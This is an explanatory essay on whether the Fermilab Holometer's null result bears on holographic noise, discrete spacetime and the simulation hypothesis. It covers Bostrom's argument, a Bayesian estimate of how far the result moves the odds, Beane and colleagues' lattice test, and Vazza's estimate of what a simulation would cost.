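Discrete spacetime also survives, and a recent model shows why. In *Emergent Space, Time, and Lorentz Symmetry from Binary Sequences* (2026), space and time arise from strings of binary digits, and a length L fluctuates by a fraction 1/√n. The number n grows with the size of the region, but the model doesn't fix how fast. The two natural choices are

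- n = L/l_P, which gives a jitter of √(L l_P), or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres for a 40-metre arm
- n = (L/l_P)², which gives a jitter of one Planck length for an arm of any size

According to the paper, the Holometer and LIGO rule out the first version. This conclusion is rough because it is based on comparing the total jitter with each instrument's sensitivity, ignoring how the jitter is spread over frequency. No foreseeable instrument could detect the second version. Space is equally discrete in both versions, so discreteness alone does not predict noise that the Holometer could have found.

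Many headlines claimed much more. Discover's *Reality Check* announced that the universe is probably not a hologram, and Futurism's *As Scientists Expect, Holometer Finds No Evidence to Support Holographic Principle* treated the experiment as a test of the principle itself. Koberlein (2015) later added a note to *Yep, The Universe Is Not A Hologram* saying that better-informed readers, including Hossenfelder, had called the post "completely wrong". Koberlein explained in the note that the experiment tested one poorly founded extrapolation of the holographic principle. In 2012, Bousso had told Cho that the team would find nothing and that people would then say the holographic principle was invalid. Hogan had been more careful than the headline writers, stating in his 2010 slides that a null result would constrain "interpretations of holography", namely those in which a Planck-scale frequency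 limit or non-commuting positions affect where bodies are.

### The dispute over Verlinde and Zurek's prediction

In 2019 the theorists Erik Verlinde and Kathryn Zurek arrived at a jitter of about the same size by a different route. They considered the region that light can cross and return from during a measurement, and treated its boundary like the horizon of a black hole. The boundary then has an entropy S of about (L/l_P)². In later work with Tom Banks, Zurek argued that an energy-like quantity belonging to the region has random fluctuations whose variance equals this entropy. Their typical size, as a fraction of the whole, is therefore

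√S / S = 1/√S ≈ l_P / L

Verlinde and Zurek predict a squared strain of this order. Multiplying it by L² gives a mean-square jitter of about L × l_P, as in Hogan's models.

Kwon sees this as support, from more widely accepted mathematics, for Hogan's original insight. But the supporters don't agree on what an interferometer should detect. Kwon argues that a later prediction by Zurek and her colleagues gives up some of the most important ideas to make the calculation easier to control. Carney and colleagues also point out that a jitter this large fits LIGO's data only if it lies outside the frequencies LIGO observes, and its proponents say it does.

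The standard calculation counts against this prediction, as it did against Hogan's. In *Geometric noise spectrum in interferometers*, Freidel and Oberfrank (2026) repeated the calculation and extended it to include gravitons that are hot or in specially prepared quantum states, which increases the noise, and the gravitational effect of fluctuations in another field. The infinities that might have signalled a breakdown did not appear, and the noise remained suppressed by the Planck scale. They conclude that a detection would need either a special state that amplifies the noise or a direct link between physics at the smallest and largest scales, which standard field theory assumes does not exist. Verlinde and Zurek propose such a link.

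Experimenters are now building smaller successors to the Holometer, including QUEST at Cardiff University, a pair of interferometers with arms 1.83 metres long. In the interferometers' first joint 10,000-second run, Patra and colleagues found no shared noise between 13 and 80 megahertz, at a strain sensitivity of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ per square root of a hertz. A noise power of one Planck time corresponds to about 2.3 × 10⁻²² in the same units, so the run was roughly a hundred times too insensitive at any one frequency to test predictions of this kind. The team plans to increase the laser power and run for a million seconds, which should improve the sensitivity to 4 × 10⁻²². Averaging over the whole frequency range would improve it further.

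GQuEST, led from Caltech, will also look for signals at megahertz frequencies, with arms about five metres long. Patra and colleagues still described it as planned in the September 2025 version of their paper.

If one of these instruments detects a signal, its team will want to know which theory it supports. Sharmila, Vermeulen and Datta (2025), in *Signatures of Correlation of Spacetime Fluctuations in Laser Interferometers*, calculated the noise from three broad classes of fluctuation, which differ in how the correlation between fluctuations at two points weakens with distance. Each class has its own pattern at low frequencies, at high frequencies and as the arm length changes. To see the whole pattern, an instrument needs to cover about a factor of 100 in frequency around the inverse of the light's round-trip time. QUEST and GQuEST should span that central frequency. LIGO's central frequency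 is about 37.5 kilohertz, above the range of its public data. LIGO is still better at detecting whether such fluctuations exist, because repeated reflections in its arms strengthen the signal. The designers of the Holometer, QUEST and GQuEST left out these reflections, partly because theorists disagreed about whether they would help.

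## Does the experiment bear on the simulation hypothesis?

### How journalists made the link

In 2014, as the Holometer began taking data, Fermilab announced that the experiment would help determine whether we live in a hologram. Characters on a television show, the press office wrote, would not know that their seemingly 3-D world exists only on a flat screen, and our own 3-D space might likewise be "just an illusion". Like Chou, the press office compared the smallest units of space to pixels. The comparison to a television show suggests that somebody made our world, although Fermilab didn't mention a simulation or anyone running one.

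Motherboard, a technology site, repeats Fermilab's description of the lasers almost word for word and adds that if the team detected movement, "we could be living in the Matrix", the simulated world of the 1999 film. BGR's *We Are About To Find Out If Our Universe Really Is A Hologram* cites a 2003 philosophy paper arguing that we probably live in a computer simulation, and correctly states that this argument has nothing to do with the experiment. It then connects the two anyway, saying that even a very good simulation would show some pixelation deep down and that Fermilab was about to look there. Even after the experiment ended in a null result, Boyle's *There's no evidence we live in a hologram … yet* introduced that result with *The Matrix*.

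Philosophers who write about testing the simulation hypothesis seem to have ignored the Holometer. Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* discusses such tests at length without mentioning it. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) answers a question about physics experiments and discusses two proposals, neither of them the Holometer.

### What Bostrom argued

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the 2003 paper, argues that at least one of these propositions is true:

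1. Humanity is very likely to go extinct before reaching a "posthuman" stage, at which it could run detailed simulations of its own past.
2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run many such simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The reasoning is mostly counting. Suppose that a fraction p of civilisations like ours go on to simulate their ancestors, that each of these runs N simulations on average, and that each simulation contains about as many people as the original history. The simulated fraction of all people is then

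pN / (pN + 1)

If p is only 1 per cent and N is a million, the fraction is 99.99 per cent. Both numbers are invented, but Greene gives an estimate that one advanced computer could simulate all of human history a million times every second, so N could be enormous. The fraction is small only if pN is small, which means the first or second proposition is true. The argument also assumes that simulated people would be conscious, and that people who can't tell whether they are simulated should treat the fraction as the probability that they are.

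The simulation hypothesis is only the third proposition in Bostrom's argument, so one can accept the argument while rejecting the hypothesis. Bostrom gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a figure.

This reasoning does not depend on what space is made of. Bostrom thinks evidence can bear on the hypothesis indirectly, by making the other two propositions more or less likely. For example, if we discovered a hazard that destroys nearly every advanced civilisation, the first proposition would become more likely and the third less likely. The Holometer did not measure anything that bears on either of the first two propositions.

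Bostrom's 2003 paper also called simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level "obviously infeasible" without radically new physics, in a passage that the newsletter simulism reprinted in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. Bostrom argued that the simulators only have to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything wrong. They can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and fill in other microscopic details when somebody looks through an electron microscope. He made an exception for systems that people deliberately build to use unobserved microscopic processes, with results they can check independently.

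### Three separate claims

Press accounts of the Holometer conflated the claims that the holographic principle is true, that spacetime is discrete, and that someone is simulating our world on a computer. Any one of these claims could be true even if the other two were false.

The best-understood holographic theories match a curved space containing gravity to a gravity-free quantum theory on the boundary of that space. The boundary theory uses ordinary continuous space and time, and it does not require anyone to be computing it.

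A world made of tiny cubes, each holding one bit that changes according to fixed rules, would have discrete space. But its capacity for information would grow with its volume, so a description of the interior would not fit on the boundary. Such a world could also exist without a computer running it.

Finally, if the simulators' own physics allowed continuous quantities, they could run a world on an analogue computer, which represents numbers with smoothly varying voltages instead of digits. The simulated space would then need no pixels. If the machine also had separate parts for every region inside that space, it would not need a boundary description either.

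In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that even if a computer could reproduce all of physics, it would not follow that anyone is running such a simulation. By analogy, he notes that spacetime can be curved without a larger flat space for it to curve in. Conversely, even if our physics were beyond any computer we could build, simulators in another universe might have more powerful machines.

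### The best case for the Holometer as a test

To get from the absence of Hogan's jitter to a conclusion about simulators, one needs something like the following premises:

1. Anyone running a simulation has finite resources.
2. A simulation run with finite resources has discrete spacetime.
3. A world with discrete spacetime shows Hogan's noise at the strength the Holometer tested.
4. An unsimulated world probably doesn't show it.

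The first three together would imply that a world without the noise is not a simulation. The fourth would make detecting the noise evidence that a world is a simulation.

The first premise is reasonable. Bostrom describes the simulators as natural beings, subject to the laws of their own universe and quite possibly finite. But that universe might allow far more powerful computers than ours does. Gwern argues in *Simulation Inferences* that the simulating universe must contain more than the world inside it, so observing our physics can give a minimum for the simulators' resources, but working out how coarse our space must be would require a maximum.

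The second premise doesn't follow from the first. A finite digital computer can't store infinitely many digits, so a simulation has to approximate something, but it doesn't have to restrict positions to a grid. For instance, a programmer can store a field as a finite list of smooth waves. Bostrom thinks a uniform grid covering the observable universe would be an extremely wasteful way to run a simulation. He expects simulators to generate only what observers see, as video games do. They could have fed independent random noise to the light detectors of the Holometer's two instruments without simulating any Planck-scale structure.

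Hossenfelder doubts that anyone could fill in details on demand like this. According to Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022), in *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?*, she asks what program could identify conscious observers and their intentions, then quickly supply the missing details without a visible inconsistency. Small-scale physics also affects large-scale events. Climate modellers replace the small scales with approximations, but this works well only because they have real observations to check against. Bostrom answers that simulators could edit the memories of anyone who noticed a mistake, or rerun the simulation from a saved point. This is hard to refute, but it also makes the hypothesis much harder to test. If Hossenfelder is right, the hypothesis becomes less plausible, but the Holometer is still no better as a test of it.

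The third premise is the weakest. Space can be discrete without any detectable jitter, as in the second version of the binary-digit model. A simulation built from a limited list of waves would have a shortest wavelength, like the one Hogan assumed in 2009, but it would show his noise only if his further assumption about positions also held, and that assumption has nothing to do with computers. There is no reason to expect jitter from a rigid grid, the most obvious way to simulate space. Such a grid would instead give space preferred directions. The predicted strength of the noise is also tied to the Planck length, and simulators could choose a cell size unrelated to it.

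The fourth premise is doubtful too. Hogan proposed the noise as a natural consequence of quantum gravity, so he expected it even in a universe with no simulators. The simulators in Bostrom's argument are re-creating their own past. A faithful copy would include holographic noise if their universe had it, and they would have little reason to add it otherwise. On this view, the noise would be about equally common in simulated and unsimulated worlds.

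### How far the result could move the odds

Bayes' rule can quantify this. It multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* put the chances at about 50–50, so even odds are a convenient starting point.

Suppose that 5 per cent of simulated worlds and 1 per cent of unsimulated worlds would show the noise. Both figures are invented, and after the objections above they are generous to the Holometer. The likelihood ratio for a null result is

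0.95 / 0.99 ≈ 0.96

which lowers the probability of a simulation from 50 per cent to about 49. For a detection the ratio is 0.05/0.01, or 5, which would have raised it to about 83 per cent. Other invented rates give different answers:

| Simulated worlds with the noise | Unsimulated worlds with the noise | Probability of a simulation after a null result | Probability after a detection |
|---|---|---|---|
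| 5% | 1% | 49% | 83% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 5% | 51% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% | 34% | 98% |

A null result matters only if a large share of simulated worlds would show the noise, as in the last row, and the third premise gave no good reason to expect that. If the rates are equal, neither result changes the probability that we live in a simulation. If simulators tend to leave out subtle effects to save effort, the third row is more accurate, and the null result is slight evidence for a simulation.

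The starting odds make little difference. Greene reads Bostrom as suggesting odds of about one to two that we live in a simulation, a probability of 33 per cent. With the first pair of rates, the null result lowers this to 32 per cent, and a detection would have raised it to 71 per cent.

Greene also concludes that a test which finds nothing unusual is only very weak evidence against a simulation, since all our observations would be part of the program. But he argues that finding an abnormality would show that we are in a simulation, because the abnormality would be either a real feature of a simulated world or an illusion created by the program. This argument works only for an abnormality that could not occur in an unsimulated world. Hogan's noise could occur in one, so even a clear detection would not have shown whether we live in a simulation.

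Greene mainly worries that a successful test might be dangerous. People running simulations to study history would have a reason to shut down one whose inhabitants had discovered they were simulated, because it would no longer resemble the history being studied. He compares such a test to finding out whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run a decisive test, though he thinks one would be difficult to design. The worry hardly applies to the Holometer, which could not have been decisive.

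### A test that starts from a method of simulation

Physicists can design a better test by assuming a particular way of simulating a universe and working out what that universe would look like from inside. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) did this in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*. Physicists already simulate the strong nuclear force, which binds protons and neutrons into nuclei, on grids a few femtometres wide (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres). The computation required grows roughly as L⁵/b⁶, where L is the width of the simulated region and b is the spacing between grid points, so halving the spacing multiplies the computation by 64. Beane and colleagues extrapolated the growth of these simulations and supposed that our universe is an early one, running on the kind of cubic grid that requires the least computation.

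Such a grid would slightly alter the magnetic properties of the electron and its heavier relative, the muon. Precise measurements of these properties limit the spacing to at most about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ metres. Cosmic rays, fast particles that reach the Earth from space, give a tighter limit. More energetic particles have shorter wavelengths, and a grid can't carry waves much shorter than its spacing, so the spacing sets a maximum energy. The most energetic cosmic rays carry roughly 10¹¹ times the energy in the mass of a proton. The spacing must therefore be below about 10⁻²⁷ metres, or about 60 million Planck lengths. If it is close to that limit, the highest-energy cosmic rays should arrive more often from some directions than from others, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube.

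This tests one kind of simulation. The Holometer offers no such test, because Hogan did not derive the noise he predicted from any method of simulation. But a natural grid that nobody was computing would produce the same pattern, so finding it would not prove that there are simulators. Failing to find it would exclude only crude simulations, because physicists already use improved grids that hide most of these effects. Beane and colleagues acknowledge this, and they think that probably only the earliest simulated universes would lack such improvements.

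Aaronson objects that spacetime pixels would plainly violate Lorentz invariance and the equivalence of all directions in space, and that physicists would have noticed long ago. Calculations by Beane and colleagues suggest, however, that a fine enough grid could escape notice in some experiments. With a spacing of about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ metres, for example, the energy levels of hydrogen would shift by about 10⁻²⁶ electronvolts, far too little to measure.

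Quantum theory makes this escape harder, because small violations of the symmetry at the scale of the grid tend to spread to ordinary energies unless many constants are adjusted very precisely. Beane and colleagues reply that a simulated universe would avoid the problem just as present-day grid calculations do. However, those calculations protect the symmetry by treating time as if it were a fourth direction of space. Moshe, a commenter on Aaronson's post, adds that no single run resembles nature, and that physicists get the answer by analysing many runs together. It is unclear how anyone could live through time inside a calculation like that. Aaronson's objection therefore remains strong against regular grids but is weaker against forms of discreteness with no fixed directions.

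### Using the holographic principle against the hypothesis

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza has used the holographic principle to argue that we do not live in a simulation. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, estimates what a simulation would cost. He starts from a limit that Bekenstein derived, according to which a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

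I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits of information. For the Earth this is about 10⁷⁵ bits. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the computer's temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Even at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation that fills space, the total is about 2.5 × 10⁵² joules. To supply it, one would have to convert the mass of about 140,000 Suns into energy, and then find roughly as much again for every step of the simulation.

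Simulating the whole visible universe in this way would take more energy than the universe contains. Vazza's least demanding case is a coarser simulation of Earth, just detailed enough to agree with observations of high-energy neutrinos, particles that pass right through the planet. Setting this up would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, but it would run far too slowly. Vazza estimates that simulating one second of history would take geological ages even on a black hole, the most powerful computer physically conceivable. He concludes that no universe with our physics could be simulating ours, although one with very different physics might.

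His figure for the Earth is the most information that an object of its size and energy could hold. It comes to around 10²⁵ bits per atom, and a simulator might need far less.

In a commentary on *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Edge and Brown (2026) object that Vazza refutes a version of the hypothesis that Bostrom never proposed. Bostrom's simulators have to reproduce people's experience but can leave out most of the planet. Bostrom writes that critiques like Vazza's "miss the point". Vazza had briefly considered this version and wrote that, once the inhabitants start doing physics experiments, keeping their experiences consistent would quickly become about as demanding as simulating the planet. According to the simulism article, he asserts this without showing it. Vazza (2026) responded on Mastodon that he stood by his view.

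Edge and Brown are right about what Bostrom proposed. But no one knows what resources it would take to keep billions of people's observations consistent with one another, so the less demanding version isn't clearly feasible either. The Holometer can't help settle this. Vazza's estimate relies on the limit on information, which the null result didn't affect.
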